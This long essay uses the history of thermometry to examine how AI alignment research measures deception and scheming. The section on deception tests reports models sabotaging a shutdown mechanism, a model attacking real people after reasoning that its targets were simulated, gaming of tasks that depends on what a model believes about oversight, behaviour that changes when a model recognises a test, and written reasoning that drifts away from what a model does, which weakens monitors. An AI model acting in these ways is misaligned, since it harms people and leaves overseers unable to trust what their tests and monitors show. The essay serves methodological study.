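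Those two fixed points were the easiest part to establish without a theory. An unmarked tube of liquid is enough to show that melting ice always brings the liquid to the same height, even if nobody knows what the height means. The boiling point was harder to establish. According to the NYU notes, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found water boiling at 101.232 degrees in 1812, and in 1842 François Marcet got ordinary water past 105 degrees in glass vessels that had held sulphuric acid. Investigators could not agree on what made water boil, but they had a practical remedy. Steam just above the water keeps a much steadier temperature than the water does, and a Royal Society committee under Henry Cavendish had recommended using the steam as early as 1777.

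Fixed points such as melting ice and boiling water don't show whether a thermometer is accurate between them. In 1772 the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc tested this by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and comparing thermometer readings with the temperature he calculated for the mixture. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, a mixture halfway between melting ice and boiling water should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

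But De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and nobody could check this without a thermometer either. The mixtures were hotter than he had calculated according to John Dalton's theory of heat, and cooler according to René-Just Haüy's.

### Regnault's comparison

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type give the same reading in the same circumstances. He did not try to prove that any thermometer gave the true temperature. He had to assume only that a body can't have two temperatures at once.

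Mercury thermometers failed. Regnault compared some made from different kinds of glass with an air thermometer, and got these readings in degrees Celsius:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

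The glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. But one can see the problem without knowing this, and without knowing whether the air thermometer was right. The last column compares the two mercury thermometers only with each other, and at 350 degrees at least one of them must have been wrong.

Air thermometers, which hold air at a nearly constant volume and measure its pressure, passed the test. At the freezing point, the air in one of Regnault's thermometers had a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury, and the air in another had a pressure of 583. When he heated both to about 340 degrees, the pressure in each rose by a factor of 2.22, and their readings differed by 0.29 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

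Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. Instruments that share a fault can still agree. His test could also have left him with two consistent types of thermometer and no way to choose between them. This would have happened if thermometers filled with sulphuric acid gas, which read almost 3 degrees lower than air thermometers near 320 degrees, had also agreed among themselves.

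Comparing different types of instrument helps reveal faults that instruments of one type share. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which relies on the electric current across a junction of two metals, to measure the freezing point of mercury. He had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer. The NYU notes give his result as −40.5 degrees, and six alcohol thermometers agreed with it to within half a degree. Instruments based on a gas, a liquid and an electric current are unlikely to share the same error. Even so, his instruments differed from one another by less than they differed from the modern figure of −38.8 degrees.

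The theory came later. William Thomson, who had worked in Regnault's laboratory, used Carnot's ideal engine to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that he and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale.

### What a deception test measures

AI researchers want to know how readily models deceive people or scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They can't observe either tendency directly, so they look at what a model writes, what it does or what happens inside it, and apply a rule that links these observations to deception. Their position is like De Luc's in 1772, but harder, because they have no sense for deception comparable to people's ability to tell hot from cold.

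Gupta and colleagues at ETH Zurich examine this research in the same position paper that compared ways of grading misaligned answers. One problem is that researchers use the same word for different things. Of two well-known tests of "situational awareness", one has models carry out tasks on a Linux computer, while the other consists largely of questions. Even the paper's own examples suggest two definitions of deception. One is systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate, and the other is making false statements that earn the model a higher reward when it has access to the correct information. A model that leaves out an awkward fact might meet only the first definition, and one that tells rewarded lies nobody believes might meet only the second. Either would do for a particular study, as long as the researchers state which one they are using.

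The same behaviour can also have several causes. Some deception benchmarks ask the model to play a role, and a model that lies in character may simply be following instructions. In one experiment, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when instructed to allow shutdown, and the experimenters described this as self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from the models' training to finish tasks.

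A test also needs a known truth to compare the model's statement with. Gupta and colleagues found that 18 per cent of the scenario prompts in DeceptionBench, a benchmark meant to tempt models into lying, lacked this ground truth. Its creators had reported that human graders agreed with its verdicts 97.1 per cent of the time, but a person and an AI judge can agree that an answer sounds dishonest even when neither can tell whether it is false.

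The team also tested two published deception probes on honest uses of false sentences, such as sarcasm, a game in which only wrong answers are allowed, a model speaking as a medieval peasant, and a translation of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these as deceptive, so they seem to respond partly to falsehood or to the subject of lying. Such a probe might still be a useful first filter, but only if real deception is fairly common. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches every case but also flags 5 per cent of honest answers will raise about 50 false alarms for each deceptive answer it catches.

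These findings don't mean that worrying behaviour is usually innocent. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines whether models that score points without doing a task as intended are just following a crude habit. In one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, the behaviour was more than a crude habit, which would not have varied with the model's beliefs. How often the model did it depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was and whether it would get points for partial success.

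Confusion about what is real does not always excuse a model's behaviour, either. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

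### Benchmarks and chimpanzees

Poor definitions are common in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the same property that psychologists' questionnaires often lack. Nine of the benchmarks concerned safety. Gupta and colleagues checked the review's published data and found that four of these nine did not define what they measured and eight had no human baseline. This is a small sample. The missing definitions matter more than the missing baselines, because few developers would be satisfied with a model that deceives its users as often as people deceive one another.

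Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that in both fields researchers readily attributed human traits to their subjects, relied on anecdotes, and described behaviour in terms of thoughts and intentions without enough evidence. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been signing separately for the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences until he studied the videotapes and saw how often Nim copied signs his teachers had just made.

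The parallel is good on method but weaker as a reason to expect that there is nothing to find. Better-controlled experiments later showed that Kanzi, a bonobo, could carry out many spoken requests he had never heard before. AI researchers can also run such controls much more easily. Nobody could show Washoe the same swan a thousand times and remove the water in half the trials, but researchers routinely change one sentence of a prompt and run it a thousand times.

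The most serious objection to demands for rigour is that waiting for better evidence can be dangerous. Stephen Casper and colleagues have pointed out that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues reply that evidence too weak to support a claim about causes can still justify action. Observing that a model behaves in a certain way, with no theory of why, can justify monitoring, follow-up studies and incident reports. Saying that the model has a hidden goal requires more evidence, such as an experiment in which changing the supposed cause also changes the behaviour.

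Other critics say that words like "deception" help researchers notice what is worth studying and help the public understand the risk. Gupta and colleagues would keep the words, provided each study defines them. That seems right, although an official who hears that a model "deceives" will probably not read the definition.

### When the model notices the test

All thermometers disturb what they measure. Suppose we put a thermometer at 20 degrees into 10 grams of water at 60 degrees. Warming the thermometer by one degree takes 2 joules, and warming the water by one degree takes about 42, so the two settle at (42 × 60 + 2 × 20)/44, or about 58.2 degrees. The reading is about 1.8 degrees too low. But we know the direction of the error, can calculate its size, and can reduce it with a smaller thermometer.

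Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can disturb tests of AI models. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings AISI published in December 2026.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits of the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the awareness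 had made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers of the audit therefore know that the test affects the behaviour it measures, but they can't correct for the effect.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had behaved better when it noticed a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly, in their written reasoning, what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

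So the size of the disturbance depends on what the model takes the test to be for, and even the direction of the disturbance can change. Thermometry has no equivalent of this, because water has no beliefs about the experiment that could change how much the thermometer cools it.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research as research assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI has built a simulation of this kind in which models consider that they might be in a test much less often than in Petri, the standard tool it is based on. In a later round of tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

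### When training acts on the indicator

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its model Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, 凤凰网科技 reports. Whatever the cause in that case, developers could weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its actions by accident, for example if they penalise the model for taking shortcuts and the penalty also applies to what it writes in its reasoning.

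A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training favours whichever raises the score. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks before the penalty and mentioned 90 of them, then took 80 afterwards and mentioned 40. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would think shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had fallen by a fifth.

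This can happen even if the model has no evaluation awareness, doesn't know that anyone reads its reasoning, and doesn't intend to hide anything, because training strengthens whatever happens to score well. Similarly, a factory that kept only the boilers whose gauges showed low pressure would end up with some safer boilers and many with broken gauges.

### Which of Regnault's checks still work

Regnault varied the glass because it should not have affected the reading. Testers can do the same with the wording of a prompt, the names in a scenario or the model that acts as judge. If the measured rate of deception changes a lot, something is wrong with the test. This check takes little work and needs no theory of deception.

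Conflicting results are harder to interpret with AI models than with thermometers, however. Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath. A prompt is part of the situation the model responds to, so two prompts are more like two baths than two thermometers. Regnault could also assume that a body has one temperature, but nobody knows whether a model has a single tendency to deceive. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, for example, behaved worse when they had to answer in Python. Two instruments applied to the same run, such as two probes that read the same internal activity, are closer to what Regnault used. If their results conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

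Deception research can also copy thermometry's use of fixed points. The nearest equivalent is a pair of models, one in which researchers have planted a known flaw and an ordinary one without it. Like the boiling point of water, these have turned out to be less fixed than people hoped, because attempts to plant a flaw do not always succeed.

Agreement between tests stops being reliable evidence when the measured system can react to them. Regnault could trust agreement between air thermometers at different pressures because, if they were faulty, their errors would probably have differed. If a model recognises every version of a test and behaves well in all of them, the results will agree perfectly and all be wrong. Rewording the scenario helps only if it changes whether the model recognises the test.

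Pouillet's check, which compares different kinds of instrument, is more likely to keep working, provided that training has not affected all of them. In the shortcuts example, developers would notice that unmentioned shortcuts had become more common only if they could identify a shortcut without relying on the model to admit it. If they then trained the model against that second indicator as well, the two indicators might continue to agree while both became less accurate.

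Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is another such check, and it directly addresses the problem of recognition. But it can cover only situations that have already come up in real use, and only behaviour that somebody can identify in the records, so a model that successfully deceived people in both settings would show no gap.

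## What the cases share, and the tests alignment researchers can apply now

Seven warning signs recur in the cases, from electricity to deception tests. The table shows where people could see each sign at the time, where they discovered it only later, and where it was a false alarm because the theory was sound or the change was harmless.

| Signal | Visible at the time | Found only later | False alarm |
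|---|---|---|---|
| Rival frameworks | Electricity in the 1730s, phlogiston in the 1780s, scurvy, much of psychology | – | One electrical fluid or two |
| Anomalies | The Leyden jar, burnt metals, Mercury's orbit, scurvy on Nares's ships | – | Uranus's orbit |
| Failed predictions | The search for Vulcan, Palmer's limit for steam engines | Genes for depression | The moon's perigee, the speed of sound |
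| Blind substitution | – | Limes for lemons, Lind's heated juice | Musschenbroek's German glass |
| Stretched designs | The Tacoma Narrows Bridge | – | The George Washington Bridge |
| Failed known-answer tests | – | Brain scans, probes, scores for sparse autoencoders | Probably the logit lens, on models that planting had damaged |
| Disagreeing measures | Mercury thermometers, the contents of calces | Rates of emergent misalignment | The mass of Neptune |

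Researchers mostly came across rival frameworks, anomalies and failed predictions without looking for them, and these signs also produced the best-known false alarms. Researchers found blind substitutions and failed known-answer tests only by running tests.

The cases differ in what was missing. The navy only needed to know which ingredient mattered. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge needed a theory of wind that partly existed in other branches of engineering. Astronomers in 1900 needed a theory that nobody had imagined, and checking could not have supplied it. The cases also differ in how soon mistakes showed, from about a month in Cornwall to several decades in the navy.

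### Hindsight and base rates

The historical cases make the signals look more reliable than they are. We know how every case ended, and several are famous because something went wrong. Hardly anyone writes the history of a bridge that stretched an existing design and stood, or of a juice supplier who changed his pipes and harmed nobody. So it is fairly easy to find fields that lacked a theory and had rival schools, but hard to count the sound fields that had rival schools too.

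Suppose, using invented numbers, that one field in five lacks the theory it needs, and that 80 per cent of those fields have rival frameworks, compared with 40 per cent of sound fields. Finding rival frameworks in a field then doubles the odds that it lacks its theory (80/40 = 2), from 1:4 to 1:2. That is a probability of 33 per cent, so the field is still probably sound.

A second signal with the same percentages would double the odds again, making them even, if it were independent of the first. But signals often have a common cause, so a long list of them may be little better evidence than one. Researchers in rival schools, for example, tend to use different measures. Suppose that among fields with rival frameworks, 95 per cent of those that lack a theory also have disagreeing measures, as do 90 per cent of the sound ones. The second signal would multiply the odds by only 1.06, raising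 the probability from 33 to 35 per cent.

With these numbers, not finding rival frameworks is stronger evidence than finding them, because it cuts the odds to a third (20/60), though this counts only if somebody has looked. Nobody knows the real percentages. If they were 60 and 50, finding rival frameworks would multiply the odds by just 1.2.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they consider. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly accepted one theory without thinking of others that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position. This is the problem of unconceived alternatives. The astronomers who ruled out Vulcan, for example, considered clouds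 of particles and small changes to Newton's law, but not the curved space and time of general relativity.

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2013) examines when failing to find rivals to a theory is evidence for it. If few or no rivals exist, a search for them will probably fail. A long search that fails should therefore make us more confident that few rivals exist, and so that the theory is right. But Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, concedes that a search may also fail because the scientists were not "diligent or clever enough".

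The strength of the argument therefore depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that a theory has no rival. If a large, experienced field would have a 95 per cent chance of finding an existing rival within ten years, ten years of failure raise the probability that there is no rival to 69 per cent. If a small, young field would have only a 30 per cent chance of finding one, ten years of failure raise that probability to 14 per cent.

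To judge how good the searchers are, Dawid looks at the field's record. If its earlier theories also had no known rivals and later passed their tests, the next one deserves more trust. His example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted with good reason before they detected the particle in 2012. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) likewise says the argument needs at least one other kind of support, such as a record of success or a theory that explains things it was not designed to explain.

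Critics doubt that the argument works even then. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that it can convince only people who already accept that something other than data can confirm a theory. Dawid's reply to another critic, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, defends the starting probabilities the argument needs as plausible in a successful research field. A young field can't use that defence because it has no record of success yet.

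An argument of this kind recently failed in computer science. In the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why people believed that certain problems could not be solved much faster. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best known method took about n² steps for n numbers, and his main reason for thinking that nobody could do much better was that many people had tried and failed. He reports that AI systems disproved three such conjectures in October 2026. The new method for 3SUM takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that is only about 1 per cent fewer, ignoring constant factors, but it is enough to refute the conjecture.

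Gasarch also discusses the belief that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He found it better supported than the other three conjectures, because a fast method for one such problem, SAT, would give fast methods for all of them. He had wished for a similar reason to believe the other three. Those three turned out to be false, which fits Dawid's view that an unsuccessful search needs other support. But four cases are too few to prove much, and another conjecture that Gasarch liked turned out to be true.

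A young field should deliberately build rival explanations. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) recommends this for physics and argues that a theory earns trust by doing well against rivals rather than by having none. If so, rival frameworks in alignment are a bad sign only when their supporters can't find a case where the frameworks' predictions differ. A field also needs a record of success, which researchers can start by writing down their predictions.

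### Record forecasts and score them

1. Before an experiment, list its possible results and give each a probability.
2. Store the list with a date, where nobody can change it.
3. After enough experiments, score the forecasts and compare them with those of someone who knew only how often each result usually occurs.

Suppose a team runs 20 fine-tuning experiments, each on a different dataset, and five of them cause broad misalignment. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if misalignment appears and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who forecast 25 per cent for every dataset would score 0.1875. A researcher forecasts 60 per cent for eight of the datasets and 10 per cent for the other twelve, and misalignment appears in four of the eight and one of the twelve. She scores 0.15,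 which is 20 per cent better.

The comparison with the base rate is essential. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 cases in which AI agents had predicted whether a proposed change to a machine-learning experiment would help. The agents predicted an improvement in 109 of the cases. They were right 58.6 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 57.7 per cent they would have achieved by always predicting an improvement.

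If specialists predict the results of many experiments no better than they would by guessing from the base rate, they probably lack a theory of what they are studying. If they predict well on familiar cases and badly on a new kind, they may have learned a pattern without knowing where it stops holding. Each forecast takes only a few minutes, but it may take dozens of experiments to separate skill from luck.

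Forecasting scores can mislead, because a language model or a simple formula can score well without any theory, and even a good theory can score badly if the effects are too small for it to rank. Researchers can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose some of the questions.

### Check whether an explanation improves forecasts

A researcher who explains a result usually feels she understands it. She can test whether the explanation is useful by giving it to people who don't know the result of the next experiment and checking whether they predict it better than they would without the explanation.

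Ning and colleagues did this with explanations written by AI agents. They used 336 planned changes to machine-learning experiments. Of these, 120 were in an artificial setting, 72 involved predicting how molecules behave in laboratory tests, and 144 involved tables of ordinary data. For each change, a language model forecast the effect in three conditions:

- with only a description of the experiment and the change;
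- with the description and the agent's explanation of why the change should matter;
- with the description and an explanation taken from a different experiment or a different run.

The study did not confirm that explanations improve forecasts. In the molecular experiments, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. But the explanations made the forecasts more consistent. When the model made the same forecast twice, the gap between its answers was 64.5 per cent smaller with the right explanation and 59.1 per cent smaller with the borrowed one. So forecasters who share an explanation can agree more closely without becoming more accurate, and a research group might mistake that agreement for progress.

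A null result like this could mean that the forecaster ignores even good explanations. To test this, Ning and colleagues wrote their own explanations for 40 artificial tasks, in which a change would help if the underlying relationship was curved but not if it was straight. The forecaster was able to use a good explanation on these tasks. Its average error fell from 6.4 percentage points with no explanation to 3.8 with a true explanation of whether the relationship was curved or straight, and rose to 8.2 with a false one.

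The study has several weaknesses. In the molecular and table experiments, the borrowed explanation came from another run of the same task with the same change, so it was often nearly as suitable as the right one. More than half of the structured explanations in the table experiments were empty, although supplying the full original text didn't clearly help either. In the artificial setting, explanations of the right change beat explanations of a different one on one measure of error, but were not confirmed to beat the description alone. The experiments were in ordinary machine learning, so the results don't show that alignment researchers' explanations are empty.

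Alignment researchers could copy the design to study emergent misalignment. Some forecasters would receive only the training data, and others would also receive either the persona account or a rival account of the same length. If a planted true explanation improved forecasts but neither account did, the field would lack a usable theory of the effect.

Forecasts take little effort if language models make them, and most of the work is in running new experiments. A good explanation can fail the test if the forecasters already know it, because reading it again won't improve their forecasts. The test can also pass a bad explanation that hints at the result, so someone who has not seen the outcome should write the explanations.

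### Run the method where the answer is known

Before using a method on a real model, researchers can run it on copies with random weights and on models with and without a planted flaw. They should decide in advance what will count as success.

If a method reports about as much structure in a random network as in a trained one, its users don't know what their results describe. If it misses most planted flaws, its failure to find natural ones is weak evidence that there are none. A single percentage can't show both problems, so researchers need to know how often the method flags flawed models and how often it flags clean ones. Suppose it flags 8 of 10 flawed models and 2 of 10 clean ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by 4, and the absence of a flag divides them by 4. If it instead flagged 8 of the 10 clean models, neither result would change the odds.

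The tests vary widely in how much computing and time they need. Comparing a trained network with 20 random copies takes about 21 times the computing of a single run, which is practical for a probe but not for a large sparse autoencoder. Good planted flaws can take weeks to make. They may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, which can make the results misleading. It helps to plant the same flaw by several training methods and report the worst result as well as the average.

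### Replace a part that supposedly does nothing

A training recipe includes the examples, their order and format, the model that generated them, the instructions that go with them, and the settings of the training program. Developers usually have an opinion about which of these matter. They can test it by changing one they think doesn't matter and checking whether the results change.

1. Write down which part of the recipe produces the desired behaviour, and which parts could change without affecting it.
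2. Train the model several times with the original recipe, to see how much the results vary by chance.
3. Replace one of the supposedly inactive parts and train it several more times.
4. Measure other behaviours as well as the one that the recipe was meant to produce.

Suppose three ordinary runs give misaligned answers 4, 5 and 6 per cent of the time, and three runs with the examples in a different format do so 11, 12 and 14 per cent of the time. Then the format matters, and whoever called it inactive was wrong. One such surprise may only mean that someone overlooked a detail. If the surprises continue, the developers don't know what their recipe depends on and can't reliably predict the effect of any later change to it.

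This takes at least six training runs, which is cheap for a small model but far too expensive for the largest ones, and the result for a small model may not hold for a large one. An unchanged result can also mislead. Like the navy with its limes, developers will see no harm from a substitution if they never test the situations in which the missing part was needed. Two parts may also be able to do the same job, so that removing either one alone changes nothing but removing both would be disastrous.

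### Compare different measures of one concept

Researchers who study deception should measure it in at least two ways that are unlikely to share a flaw, such as from the model's actions and from its internal activity. This test takes little work if they already have records of both.

Suppose two detectors each flag 100 of 1,000 conversations as deceptive. If the detectors were unrelated, they would both flag about 10 of the same conversations by chance. If they share 80, they are probably detecting something in common. If they share 20, they have little in common, and at least one is not a good measure of what its users call deception.

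Low agreement between detectors suggests that the concept needs a better definition or that a detector is faulty, but it does not show which. Low agreement may also be harmless, if one detects false statements and the other detects omissions. High agreement is reassuring only if the detectors are independent. They are not independent if developers trained them on the same labels or trained the model to satisfy both.

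### List the effects that grow with scale

Before using a method on a larger model, developers can list every quantity that will exceed its tested range, as the reviewers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could have done with the bridge's ratios. The list should include the model's size, the length of its tasks, the number of copies working together, the tools it can use and the amount of reinforcement learning. Next to each item, they can write the largest value anyone has tested, the value they plan to use, and how quickly a problem might grow between the two.

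Some effects grow much faster than people expect. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake at each step makes it at least once in about 1 per cent of 10-step tasks and 63 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. The number of pairs of agents that could interfere with each other rises from one with two agents to 4,950 with 100 agents.

A missing theory shows up here as a blank in the last column. If nobody can say how an effect will grow, or at what size it would overwhelm a safeguard, then the safeguard's success at the present size is poor evidence that it will work at the next. Writing the list takes an afternoon, but the experiments to fill in the blanks may take months. The list will also raise many false alarms, and its worst fault is that it leaves out any effect nobody has thought of.

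### Write down the assumptions

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many results since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all 2ⁿ choices always settles the question. The hypothesis stated that, for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

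OpenAI's method needs about 2^(f × n) steps, where f is a constant times

log log n / √(log n).

If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant, f is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴, 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. It shrinks very slowly but eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies had their proofs checked by computer.

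No experiment could have revealed this, because OpenAI's method just tries every choice on any problem small enough to run. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method does something different only when the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

Yet specialists could identify the affected results within weeks, because papers that relied on the hypothesis had named it. An example of their usual form involves the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point once in a network whose lines don't cross.

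1. There is a recipe that turns any 3-SAT problem of size s into such a network with about s² points, and the network has a round trip only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.
2. A fast method for networks would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT.
3. If the hypothesis holds, no method can solve all networks of n points in fewer than about 2^(c√n) steps, for some fixed c.

The recipe in the first step is still valid, and only the hypothesis in the third no longer holds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new methods don't contradict. For networks of this kind, the weaker hypothesis still rules out any method that takes about 2^(n^c) steps, for any c below 1/2. The paper also gives a general rule for such replacements and lists the old and new limits for about twenty kinds of problem. Most of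 the limits became only slightly weaker.

The replacement can't preserve differences as fine as the one between k and k log k in an exponent. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovered some of these differences from another established assumption, proving seven new limits, six of which match the old ones apart from a technical condition. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation gives no evident shortcut for the problems the paper studies, mostly because their solutions have to be connected, and expressing connectivity as a 3-SAT problem takes too many variables.

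Losing a premise doesn't make a conclusion false. Lance Fortnow stresses this in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), and adds that the new method yields no new results for several famous problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route. A *WIRED* headline had called decades of research irrelevant, and readers could check that claim against individual results because the assumption had been written down. By contrast, it took about forty years to discover why lime juice had failed Nares, because nobody had written down that the navy's remedy depended on the kind of fruit.

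Alignment papers could state their assumptions in the same way:

- the model did not recognise the test;
- its written reasoning reflects how it chose its actions;
- natural flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones;
- the result for this model also holds for larger ones.

For each assumption, the authors would give their evidence, say what observation would refute it, and mark which conclusions depend on it. If someone later refuted it, a search of published papers would show which safety claims to check again. Researchers can also practise by supposing that one assumption is false and seeing whether they can tell which of their conclusions survive. If they can't, or if colleagues on the same project disagree, they have a set of results and a general impression of why these should hold, rather than a theory from which their conclusions follow.

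The list takes a few hours for each paper, and someone has to maintain it. It is also much less reliable in alignment than in mathematics, because a mathematician has to use every assumption in a proof openly, while an experiment can depend on conditions that nobody has noticed. Du Fay's successors would not have listed "there is no second conductor on the other side of the glass" among the conditions for their rule about insulation. Naming an assumption also doesn't make it true. Researchers carefully stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis thousands of times without learning that it was false.

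### Research norms, and the cost of delay

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles that would make several of these habits standard. Among other things, researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures, have independent teams try to break important results, and keep an "uncertainty register" of assumptions, known gaps and ways a claim could fail.

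In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and he judged all of them himself. New papers also can't cite replications that nobody has had time to do, so the zero probably makes the field look worse than it is. In a separate audit of eight papers, structured lists of assumptions were almost entirely absent. Alignment researchers seem willing to admit uncertainty, but they do so in a form that would be hard to search when an assumption fails.

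One objection is that all this slows down urgent work. Developers won't stop improving their models while alignment researchers replicate one another's experiments, so a safeguard that arrives six months late may protect nobody. Teams can also treat the requirements as paperwork and fill in an uncertainty register without thinking, just as a psychologist can register a hypothesis that no theory implies. Navaie suggests random audits to discourage this, but audits also take time.

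The objection is convincing against applying every test to every project, but Navaie doesn't ask for that. Under his scheme, people doing exploratory work would only label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a short list of uncertainties. The full set of checks would apply to claims used to justify releasing a model or to make policy.

The objection is weak for the less demanding tests. Suppose a check takes two days at the start of a 40-day project. It saves time overall if it prevents more than one project in 20 from being wasted, and the share wasted in research on genes for depression was far higher. Recording a forecast or listing assumptions takes less than two days. The more demanding tests are harder to justify as a way to save time, but they matter most when a developer is about to rely on a method. If the method doesn't work, a quick result may be worse than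 none, because people who believe they have a safeguard are less likely to look for another.
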